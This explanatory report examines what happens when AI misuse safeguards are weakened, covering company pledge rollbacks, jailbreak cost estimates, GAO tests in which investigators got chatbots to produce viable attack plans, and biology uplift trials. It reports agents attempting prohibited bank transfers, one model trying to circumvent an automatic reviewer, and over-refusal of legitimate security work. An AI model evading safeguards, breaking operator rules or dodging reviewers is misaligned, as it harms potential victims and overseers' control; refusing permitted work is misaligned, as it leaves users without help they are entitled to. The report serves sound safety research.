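# What happens when AI safeguards are withdrawn or weakened, and what evidence would show it

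## Safeguards, their withdrawal and the comparison that matters

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing or assisting harm. For example, a chatbot may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, or a company may close the account of a customer who uses its model to write fraudulent emails. Developers also loosen safeguards, remove them or release new products without them, sometimes because safeguards make a product worse for ordinary users. It is hard to establish how such a change affects real-world fraud, abuse or attacks, because a model's answer is rarely all a person needs to do harm, and the same answer may be available elsewhere.

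### Kinds of safeguard

The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, divides technical safeguards against misuse by where they act. System safeguards prevent a person who already has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, while access safeguards keep that person out altogether. Maintenance safeguards keep both effective over time, as people find new ways around them. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, described most of the measures that developers use:

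- Data filtering: the developer removes dangerous material before training, as OpenAI did with violent and sexual images for its image generator DALL-E 2.
- Refusal training: the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests.
- Input and output filters: separate software checks what users ask and what the model produces, and blocks certain categories.
- Monitoring and account bans: the company looks for signs of misuse and cuts off the users responsible.
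- Access limits: the company checks customers' identities, or offers a risky model only to users it has vetted.
- Watermarks and stored outputs: investigators can use these to trace a text or image back to the system that made it.

Most of these safeguards work reliably only while the company runs the model on its own servers and users don't have the model's files. A user who has the files can often switch a safeguard off. Anderljung and Hazell noted that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could do this by deleting a few lines of code.

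### Forms of withdrawal

Withdrawal means removing a safeguard, weakening it, or releasing a feature or model without a safeguard that comparable releases had. The simplest form is loosening a filter so that it lets through requests it used to stop. A company can also launch a feature with no filter. It can reverse either change quickly, by tightening the filter or pulling the feature.

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, is harder to undo. Anyone can then download and run this "open-weight" model, and its maker can no longer enforce or restore safeguards. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that small teams can cheaply strip safeguards from such models, and that the French company Mistral released some models without safeguards so that users could work out their own moderation. When the US administration considered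 limits on open-weight models in July 2026, much of the AI industry opposed them in an open letter, according to Masnick (2026), a critic of such limits.

Two other forms of withdrawal leave the current product unchanged. A company may drop a commitment about how it will handle future models, and a legislature may delay when a legal duty takes effect. In either case, the company may keep its safeguards anyway, so any effect on harm comes later and depends on what the company then decides.

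### The July 2026 review of company commitments

A central finding of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven outside experts grade nine AI companies on evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. No company earned more than a C+.

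The best-documented case is Anthropic's. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, tied levels of model capability to required protections and committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time. Anthropic replaced that policy on February 24, 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to build the protections for the highest levels alone. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it publishes safety goals that it describes as nonbinding. Competition was also part of the reasoning. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions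 to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive who had told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

OpenAI's framework contains a different sort of exception, which allows the company to adjust its safeguards in view of the risks that other developers' releases already pose. According to the Future of Life Institute, the overall risk of severe harm must not increase, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than those of other developers. Because of the first condition, OpenAI can apply the rule only if it can estimate how withdrawing a safeguard would affect harm in the world.

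According to Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute behind the review has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several panel members share its concerns. The institute acknowledges that it relied mainly on public information and could not verify what companies reported. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, reached a similar result with a more granular method. It scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, found a median of 18 percent, and concluded that some commitments had weakened "without clear justification". This only partly corroborates the review, because SaferAI also supplied indicators and background evidence for the institute's chapter on safety frameworks. For Anthropic, at least, the company's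 own announcement confirms the basic fact.

The four companies mostly gave up promises about future models. Anthropic kept the filters it has used since May 2025 to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and its revised policy provides for maintaining or improving them. The reviewers also considered complaints about safeguards on products already in use. They cited a lawsuit in which the family of Adam Raine alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time, and reports that people had used xAI's chatbot Grok to make nude images of others, including minors. But the index has no estimate of how much harm any withdrawal caused. Its grades for "current harms" rely heavily on standard tests of model behaviour, and the reviewers cautioned that good scores occur alongside serious harm from deployed products.

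### From intention to harm

Tests of model behaviour are not enough to show harm, because a model's output comes in the middle of a longer sequence of events. Someone intends to do harm and tries to use an AI system, which may or may not produce something useful. The person must then succeed in carrying out the act, and the act must hurt someone. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses a model to write "spear phishing" emails, which are fraudulent messages tailored to their recipients. The first harm occurs only if an employee is fooled and the criminal gets into the company's files. The larger damage occurs only if the criminal then does something further, such as selling an arms manufacturer's secrets to a hostile state.

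Each step has its own obstacles, many of which have nothing to do with AI. Anderljung and Hazell observe that a toxin's design is useless without the ingredients and the means to make it, and a propaganda campaign needs social media accounts that look authentic. A model's refusal therefore matters most when its answer was what the person lacked, and less where later defences are good. If staff recognise phishing emails and few employees can open sensitive files, a looser filter on the chatbot may change very little.

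School phone bans show that a restriction can reduce the behavior it targets but have little effect on later outcomes, so how successful it looks depends on which of these is measured. *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) studied US schools that had pupils lock their phones in pouches. Phone use fell substantially, according to both location signals from the phones and teachers' reports. In schools with all-day bans, the share of students using phones in class for non-academic purposes dropped from 61 to 13 percent, according to Whiteboard Advisors' summary, *What did the largest study on school cellphone bans find*. But average effects on test scores were close to zero, with modest gains in high schools and small losses in middle schools, and the study found little evidence that the bans affected the online bullying pupils perceived.

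*School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing, phone use* (Goodyear, Randhawa and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 schools in England that barred recreational phone use with 10 that allowed it. Pupils at the stricter schools spent about 40 minutes less on their phones during school time, but the researchers found no evidence of a difference over whole weekdays or weekends. This would fit with pupils catching up at home. A blocked chatbot user may likewise go to another model or a search engine, which is known as substitution.

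### The safeguard effect

What a safeguard achieves is a difference between two versions of the same period:

safeguard effect = expected harm without the safeguard − expected harm with it

"Expected" means averaged over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Everything else stays the same in both versions: the model, the people who want to misuse it, the other tools they can use and their targets' defences. A positive number means the safeguard reduces harm. The number can also be zero, or negative if, for instance, blocked users move to a service where nobody watches for misuse.

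If a company removes a filter in March, nobody can observe what would have happened in April with the filter still on. That unobserved outcome is the counterfactual, and every estimate of a safeguard's effect depends on a substitute for it. Poor substitutes lead to three common errors.

One mistake is to compare outcomes after a change with those before it, as if nothing else had changed. Suppose that reported frauds involving a chatbot rise from 100 a month to 130 after its maker loosens a filter. If growth in the number of users would have brought the figure to 125 anyway, the looser filter accounts for only 5 of the 30 extra frauds. Allcott and colleagues guarded against this mistake in their study of phone pouches, which schools adopted at different times. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change at schools that adopted pouches with the change over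 the same period at schools that had not, so that a national trend in test scores is not mistaken for an effect of the pouches. The method works only if scores in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the pouches.

Another error is to compare a guarded model with no AI at all. If people with a guarded chatbot do no better at a dangerous task than people with only a search engine, the safeguards may have held back real help, or the model may have had little help to give. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations unless some participants use the same model with its safeguards switched off. Without that group, the trial measures what the guarded product adds, which is worth knowing, but not the effect of removing the safeguards.

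The last mistake is to count blocked requests as prevented harm. A filter that blocks 10,000 requests for malicious code will have prevented fewer than 10,000 attacks, because some of the requests will have come from students or security staff, and others from people who rephrased the question and got an answer, or who would have failed later for lack of skill. The count can also rise because more people are trying to get malicious code, or because the filter has become too sensitive.

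The before-and-after error is an example of confounding, in which some other factor influences both the thing under study and the outcome, and produces a link between them that looks like cause and effect. Goodyear and colleagues found that pupils who spent more time on their phones had worse mental wellbeing. Phones could make pupils unhappy, but unhappy pupils could also reach for their phones, or trouble at home could lead to both. Weiss and Bonell (2025), in *Smartphone use and mental health*, warned that most studies of the subject show correlation and do not adjust for confounders. With AI, the obvious confounder is the release schedule. A company may loosen a filter in the same week that it launches a more capable model and attracts new users, and press coverage may then prompt more victims to come forward.

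Researchers can reduce confounding by comparing similar groups. Goodyear and colleagues grouped schools by characteristics such as region, size and the share of pupils from poor families before inviting them to take part. This method accounts only for recorded differences. If researchers instead randomly assign the safeguard to some users, schools or regions, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including traits nobody measured. With enough participants, a clear difference in outcomes must then come from the safeguard. Companies often change safeguards for everyone at once, which leaves no such comparison group.

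### Two opening positions

Supporters of safeguards argue that they prevent real harm because many people who consider misusing an AI system have limited skill and patience, and can be stopped by an obstacle that would not stop an expert. A company that runs its own model can also notice misuse and ban the person responsible. Anderljung and Hazell defend restrictions on AI capabilities where the potential harm is high, other measures are insufficient and the restriction can be narrow. Supporters can also point to misuse where safeguards are weak or absent. Bernardi and colleagues, for example, cite sexual deepfakes and child abuse imagery that people made with open-weight models. These cases show that people misuse models without enforceable safeguards, but not how many of them would have found another way if safeguards had been in place.

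Sceptics argue that safeguards mostly inconvenience people who have other tools, and that only marginal risk should count, meaning the risk a system adds beyond what those tools already make possible. Safeguards also hinder legitimate use. DALL-E 2 once rejected a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat, and a filter on virology can obstruct students and medical researchers. Anderljung and Hazell accept that restrictions can reduce legitimate use more than misuse. In 2024 Bernardi and colleagues also judged that the impact of safeguard failures had so far been fairly limited, although they expected this to change with more advanced systems. That judgement is now dated, because by mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute was describing an Anthropic model, Mythos, that had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and written working attacks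 for them.

The disagreement is largely about facts: how many people give up when a model refuses, how many of the others have a tool that works as well, and how often the model's answer was the one thing they lacked. We have no reason to expect the same answers for every kind of harm. When someone makes a nude image of a classmate, the image itself is nearly all of the harm, so a filter that blocks it prevents most of the harm unless another app will make the image. By contrast, someone who gets a recipe for a toxin still has much to do before they have a weapon.

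## How much a safeguard blocks, of harmful and of legitimate use

A safeguard reduces misuse by blocking some requests and making answers to others harder to get. Researchers can measure both effects in a test. They also need to know how often the safeguard blocks people with good reasons to ask, because some of them are defending networks or studying diseases.

### How testers measure a safeguard

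Testers start with a list of requests the system should refuse, such as questions about producing a toxin or breaking into a company's network. They then spend hours or days trying to get useful answers, usually for pay. A subject expert or a second AI model grades each answer. The grading needs care because a model can stop refusing and still give an answer too vague or wrong to help anyone. The AI Security Institute (AISI) proposed a step-by-step plan for these assessments in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* and published a template for developers, hoping to make the assessments more rigorous and uniform.

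The results can be plotted as a curve, with the time testers have spent on the horizontal axis and the share of requests the system has fulfilled on the vertical axis. In a hypothetical example, testers might have answers to 5 percent of the requests after ten minutes, 20 percent after two hours and 80 percent after seven hours. If the safeguard is weak, the curve rises almost immediately. Without a safeguard, the curve starts near the top because the model answers nearly every request from the start.

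People usually summarise such a test with either the block rate or the evasion cost. The block rate is the share of harmful requests that the safeguard stops. The evasion cost is the time or money a person must spend to get past it, for instance to get the system to fulfil three quarters of the requests.

Measurements of how much harmful and legitimate use a safeguard blocks both depend on what counts as success. Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker announced a "jailbreak", a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. The company replied that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Outsiders cannot settle a dispute like that without an agreed rule for judging success.

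### Why evasion cost is the better guide to behaviour

Developers often publish block rates. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got through fell from 41 percent to 8.5 percent.

But a person who is refused can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59 percent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because a model may refuse one question however the user words it, and the company may close the account after the third try. So two safeguards with the same block rate can differ greatly in how much skill and time it takes to get past them.

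*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would spend to find a "universal jailbreak" for each of four leading models. FAR.AI defined this as a reusable technique that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or cybersecurity. It ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against the models under identical conditions, then calculated the cost for an attacker with the same tools. For Grok 4.5, the cost was $58 for a technique that worked in every field tested and $24 for cybersecurity alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

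GPT-5.6 Sol looks mediocre on OpenAI's measure and excellent on FAR.AI's, probably because OpenAI's 59 percent covers only refusals by the model itself, while an attacker must also get past the separate filters OpenAI runs around it. Someone who ranked models by published block rates could therefore misjudge which is hardest to misuse.

The time and money needed to evade a safeguard are also easier to connect to what people do, which makes them more useful for estimating expected harm. A person gives up when evasion takes more time or money than they are willing or able to spend, and researchers can compare the hours or dollars required with the patience, skill and money of different kinds of attacker.

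FAR.AI's headline figures assume a low-effort attacker, and for some models jailbreaking expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The dollar amounts also cover only the search for a technique. Once somebody publishes a working one, other people pay almost nothing to use it until the developer blocks it.

### The GAO's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, tested the safeguards of the four most used AI platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok (*Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, 2026). In spring 2026 its investigators posed as ordinary users (Meyer, *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, 2026). GAO randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, a bombing with mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid, and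 did not disclose which platform produced which plan.

All four platforms applied safeguards by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts. The investigators overcame the safeguards every time with common techniques, and each platform produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them viable. According to Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, the investigators noted flaws in the plans, with misplaced roads in one case and, in another, high walls that would have made the targets hard to see.

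All four platforms resisted at first, so a tester who counted only first replies might have given each of them some credit. Evading the safeguards still took less than 12 hours. This is good evidence that motivated, salaried investigators could get past the safeguards on widely used products in spring 2026. Mascaro reports that Anthropic did not dispute that "a determined tester" can extract harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, though the company could not verify GAO's findings.

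The tests leave more doubt about ordinary attackers. GAO cautioned that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Its investigators also had no reason to fear the police, and they could not give up after a refusal or a suspended account, because their task was to find out whether they could succeed. Someone who intends to bomb a building may take a suspension as a warning that the company has noticed, and stop or go elsewhere. A less committed person may stop at the first refusal.

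The sample was also small. Investigators ran the experiment once per platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). A team with a 50% chance of success on each platform would still succeed on all four one time in 16. The tests also covered the products available that spring. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models, and all four companies said they had since improved their safeguards.

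GAO noted that the information was not new, but that the platforms assembled it into plans within hours, work that might otherwise have taken weeks or months. To measure how much time this would save an attacker, researchers would need a comparable team to work on the same plans without AI.

### What the best safeguards now demand of experts

AISI employs specialists to attack safeguards, often before a model's release, so its figures show how long a safeguard delays professional attackers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports vulnerabilities in every system AISI had tested. But for biological misuse, finding a universal jailbreak took 40 times as much expert effort on one leading model as on another released six months earlier. *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), by Davies, who leads AISI's team of simulated attackers, describes a similar increase in time, from 10 minutes to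 7 hours over six months.

The gains were uneven. Davies contrasted 5 hours of work to get past safeguards against biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers had evidently concentrated on the dangers they considered worst, so judging the whole product by the biology figure would have overestimated its protection against fraud, for example. Davies also found that a model's general ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks. If safeguards improve because companies spend money and staff time on them, a company that stops doing so cannot count on its next model being harder to jailbreak just because it is more capable.

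In spring 2026, AISI researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied for the test, including tasks in which the model acted over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports that the jailbreak took about six hours.

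For the next model, GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's safety documentation. The jailbroken model seemed to keep its hacking ability. OpenAI blocked the specific techniques before release, but AISI expected that further work would uncover similar ones.

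FAR.AI failed to break GPT-5.6 Sol that July, but it tested a later version and used automated attacks instead of specialists who adapt to what they see, so its result does not contradict this. Together, the results suggest that the best safeguards stop someone with little skill and a few hundred dollars, and delay an expert team by several hours to a few days. However, less skilled attackers may gain the experts' advantage. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

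Each result applies to a particular version of a safeguard, because developers keep changing them. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, on June 12, 2026, the US government barred non-US citizens from using Claude Fable 5, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let the model search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended the model for everyone. On June 30 it announced the model's return with a new system for detecting jailbreak attempts. FAR.AI published its favourable result for Fable 5 four weeks later.

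### Agents: attempted and effected violations

An AI agent uses software tools to act for its user, for example by moving money or changing files. Developers can put a check between the agent and the tool to block any prohibited action the agent attempts. Anyone measuring such a system has to count attempted actions separately from those that take effect.

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) did this with a simulated bank. The rules forbade transfers above $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger payment to get round the limit. The researchers gave each request to a model in three settings: without tools, so that it could only reply in text; with tools and software that blocked prohibited transfers; and with tools and software that recorded violations but let them through. The requests were ordinary payment instructions,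 some with an added complication, and none was a jailbreak.

The open-weight model Llama 3.1 never broke the rules when it could only write. With tools, it and a smaller model, Mistral 7B, broke them or tried to at these rates:

| Type of request | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 63% | 0% |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Arithmetic required before the transfer | 82% | 57% |
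| Claimed override by an administrator | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

For requests that required arithmetic, Yu and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 attempted violations in 82 percent of runs and that violations took effect in 41 percent. They infer that the checks suppressed nearly half of the unsafe attempts. But the 41 percent probably combines runs with and without blocking, because each type of request had 50 of each, and 41 percent of 50 is not a whole number of runs. Nothing could take effect in the blocked runs, so all 41 violations would have come from the 50 runs without blocking, or 82 percent of them. The agent therefore tried to break the rule about four times in five, and whether it succeeded depended only on whether the check was blocking.

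Removing an outer check could therefore raise harm suddenly. Suppose an agent attempts a prohibited action in 82 of 100 tasks and a check catches 99 percent of those attempts. Fewer than one gets through, compared with all 82 if the check is removed. A company that looked only at past damage would see an almost clean record and might conclude that the check was unnecessary. It would have to examine the log of blocked attempts to learn what the check had prevented.

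We can infer little about current products from the 82 percent figure, because both models are old and the researchers designed the requests to provoke failures. They warn that such rates exceed those in routine use. Newer agents can do far better on some measures. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* cites an OpenAI simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra never tried to circumvent an automatic reviewer, compared with a rate of 5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI found in September 2026 that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. An agent's good record with one check is therefore weak evidence that a different check can be removed.

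### Blocked legitimate use

A safeguard that refused every request would block all the harmful ones, so testers also need the false-positive rate, which is the share of legitimate requests that a safeguard blocks.

The most detailed figures come from people defending computer networks. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a US contest in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt had a defensive purpose, and the AI refused 12.2 percent of them outright. Refusals were most common for some of a defender's most important work: 43.8 percent for system hardening (closing off weak points before an attack), 34.3 percent for analysing malicious software and 18.9 percent for responding to an incident. The AI refused none of the requests to analyse logs, which rarely contain words associated with attacks.

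Words such as "exploit" and "payload" made a refusal 2.72 times as likely. Stating a legitimate purpose did not help. When Campbell's team took refused prompts and removed statements that the user had authorisation, the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. Campbell regards this as a defect, and it was one for the students. But a model cannot verify a typed claim of authority, and Anthropic's reply to GAO concerned testers who misrepresented their purpose. If models accepted such claims, both honest defenders and anyone willing to lie would get more help. Campbell proposes establishing authorisation outside the prompt, as part of the system.

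Biologists face a similar problem, although the published numbers are less detailed. Fable 5 has filters for biology, cybersecurity and the development of advanced AI models. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that these filters trigger on something like 5 percent of a user's natural queries, which an older model then answers. He thought the filters were imprecise but understood why Anthropic would rather block too much than too little.

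Even a modest false-positive rate means that most of the requests a filter blocks are legitimate, because malicious requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 99 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 malicious ones and about 50,000 legitimate ones.

Blocking legitimate use often causes only annoyance or lost time, but in security it can also increase harm. If 100 break-ins are attempted each month and 20 succeed, a new filter that discourages a tenth of the attackers leaves 90 attempts. But if the filter also slows defenders enough to raise the attackers' success rate from 20 to 23 percent, nearly 21 break-ins succeed, slightly more than before. Campbell argues that refusals do slow the response to attacks, and that attackers face no equivalent constraint. The contest data show that refusals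 occurred, but not how many systems the students lost because of them, so it is unknown how large this effect is or whether it outweighs the harm the filters prevent.

How far developers can avoid the trade-off is disputed. In *An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning* (2026), the Center for Internet Security judged, with moderate confidence, that AI models were unlikely to improve their safety measures much while keeping full functionality for legitimate users. Its analysts worked between August and December 2025, and FAR.AI's results suggest that some developers have since made their safeguards much stronger. Fable 5's false alarms suggest that this involved some loss of functionality. Developers also try to reduce the trade-off by vetting users. Futurum Group mentions programmes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, some of which give approved defenders access to capabilities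 the general public does not get.

### GovAI's proposals for comparable reporting

The figures so far come from different request lists, graders and kinds of attacker, so they can't be ranked together. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published seven recommendations to address this for biological misuse in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026).

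It asks developers to test against shared benchmarks and break the results down by type of biological risk. It also asks them to publish false-positive rates on harmless prompts, so that a company could not improve its score simply by making its model refuse more. Developers would also report, in a standard form, how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs afterward, because a jailbreak that degrades the model's abilities is much less dangerous than one that leaves them intact.

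GovAI wants a separate report for each major way of offering a model. A company may sell the same model through a consumer app and a service for programmers, with different filters on each, and a single score would hide which filters are weaker. Separate reports would also expose an easily missed form of withdrawal, in which a company keeps its safeguards on the main product but offers the model elsewhere with fewer.

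Other recommendations would have developers specify in advance how safeguards must strengthen as a model gives more help with biology, and explain how they reassess safeguards when new findings emerge. GovAI also proposes access programmes for vetted researchers, with extra oversight to compensate wherever a company relaxes the model's restrictions.

These reports would make it much easier to see what a company had given up when it changed a safeguard. GovAI acknowledges that they would still be incomplete, because current evaluations focus on safeguards in the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches what it describes as a preliminary framework, which combines all of these into "safeguard levels" for judging whether a product is adequately protected against different kinds of attacker.

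### Attempts, persistence and consequences

Even a perfectly standardised test uses a list of requests that somebody wrote, so it doesn't measure how many people send such requests in real life. A safeguard that stops 99 percent of a million malicious requests lets through 10,000, far more than the 50 let through by one that stops half of a hundred.

Testers also cannot find out which users give up after a refusal. FAR.AI argues that an attacker whom one model refuses is "unlikely to give up" and will probably try several others. That is plausible for a committed attacker, but it is an assumption, since FAR.AI's experiment used automated prompts rather than people who wanted to do harm. A company could learn more by checking its own records for what accounts do in the hours after a refusal, but it would still not know whether a user who stopped had lost interest or switched to a competitor.

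The test also ends when the model answers. GAO's investigators stopped once they had the plans, so their test didn't show whether an attacker would have done better with such a plan than without one.

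## Controlled trials of how much an unguarded model helps

A chatbot's plan or recipe adds to harm only if people do better with it than they would without it. Researchers call this improvement "uplift". The best way to measure it is a randomised trial, in which everyone attempts the same task but only a randomly chosen group may use the model. Most of these trials concern biology, where one successful attack could kill many people and lack of skill is among the main obstacles.

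### Uplift as a ceiling

Where the threat is people using a model, a safeguard can prevent no more harm than the unguarded model would add. Suppose that 5 of every 100 people who attempt something dangerous succeed with the internet alone, and 8 succeed with an unguarded model. A perfect safeguard would bring the number back to 5 and so prevent three successes. The other five people never needed the model. In general:

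harm with unguarded model − harm with guarded model ≤ harm with unguarded model − harm with no AI

The left side is the safeguard effect, and the right side is the harm the unguarded model adds. The inequality holds as long as people with a guarded model do at least as much harm as people with no AI. That is usually a safe assumption, but it could fail if a company spots an attacker and alerts the police, who then stop an attack that would have gone ahead without AI.

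If uplift for a threat is close to zero, removing the safeguard adds almost no risk from that threat, however many requests the safeguard used to block. High uplift is weaker evidence that removal would add much risk, because the safeguard may be easy to evade or other tools may give the same help.

A trial also misses some of the successes a safeguard could prevent. Everyone in it is given the task, so it can't measure how many people would make an attempt only because a model made it look feasible. If the model in the example also raised the number of attempts from 100 to 150, successes would rise from 5 to 12, and a safeguard could prevent at most seven instead of three.

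### The Active Site trial

The largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June 26 to August 22, 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied biological subjects. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions and were paid hourly, with a bonus at the end.

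An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The internet group could read forums but not post on them, and the organisers blocked every AI tool they knew of. The models ran without safety classifiers, which filter inputs and outputs. Hong and colleagues mention no other change, so the models presumably kept their refusal training.

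Together, the five tasks imitated "reverse genetics", the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. The three core tasks were to keep human cells growing (cell culture), assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and produce the virus in cells. The other two tested whether participants could handle small volumes of liquid precisely and measure RNA. Staff gave participants goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The judges did not know which group had produced each sample.

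Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

The evidence that AI helped was strongest for cell culture. With AI, 68.8 percent of participants succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent without it, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a significant difference. But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be nearly one in five.

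Because so few people finished the core tasks, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). Given the assumptions of the analysis, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%.

AI users also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. At every step except the last one in molecular cloning, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed it. The 22 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. A separate analysis of each task put the probability that AI helped people progress at between 81 and 96 percent.

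### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

A result is not statistically significant when chance alone could easily have produced it. The lack of significance does not show that the true effect is zero. The confidence interval for the main result includes the possibility that the model cuts novices' success rate by three quarters and the possibility that it multiplies that rate by 2.6.

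The interval is wide because only nine people completed the core tasks. Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, and a trial with about 75 people per group would have had a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference. Surveyed experts and forecasters had also expected more success, 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6 percent, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12 percent.

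The trial is more informative about large gains. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups, calculated from the published counts, runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to about 7 points in favour of the AI group. The 22-point gain that Active Site planned for is well outside that range. For these novices, tasks and models, removing the filters probably added at most about seven successes per 100 attempts. An increase of that size would be alarming for attempts to start a pandemic, though modest for attempted fraud.

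### A computer-based trial and a laboratory pilot

Novices gained far more in a trial by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, in which they answered questions and wrote code instead of doing experiments. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds, typically did a single coding task, either with AI or without it.

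AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which is somewhat larger than the roughly 3.5-fold increase in accuracy. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 27.7 percent with AI and 5.1 percent without it, while experts with only the internet scored 22.2 percent.

The exception was a long exercise in designing a virus, where the AI group scored 53.4 percent and the internet group 58.2 percent. The researchers had given every participant the published paper the exercise was based on, and they suspect that this left less for AI to add. If so, an AI safeguard may make little difference once someone has the key document. But the exercise is weak evidence for this, because the instructions accidentally omitted a required section.

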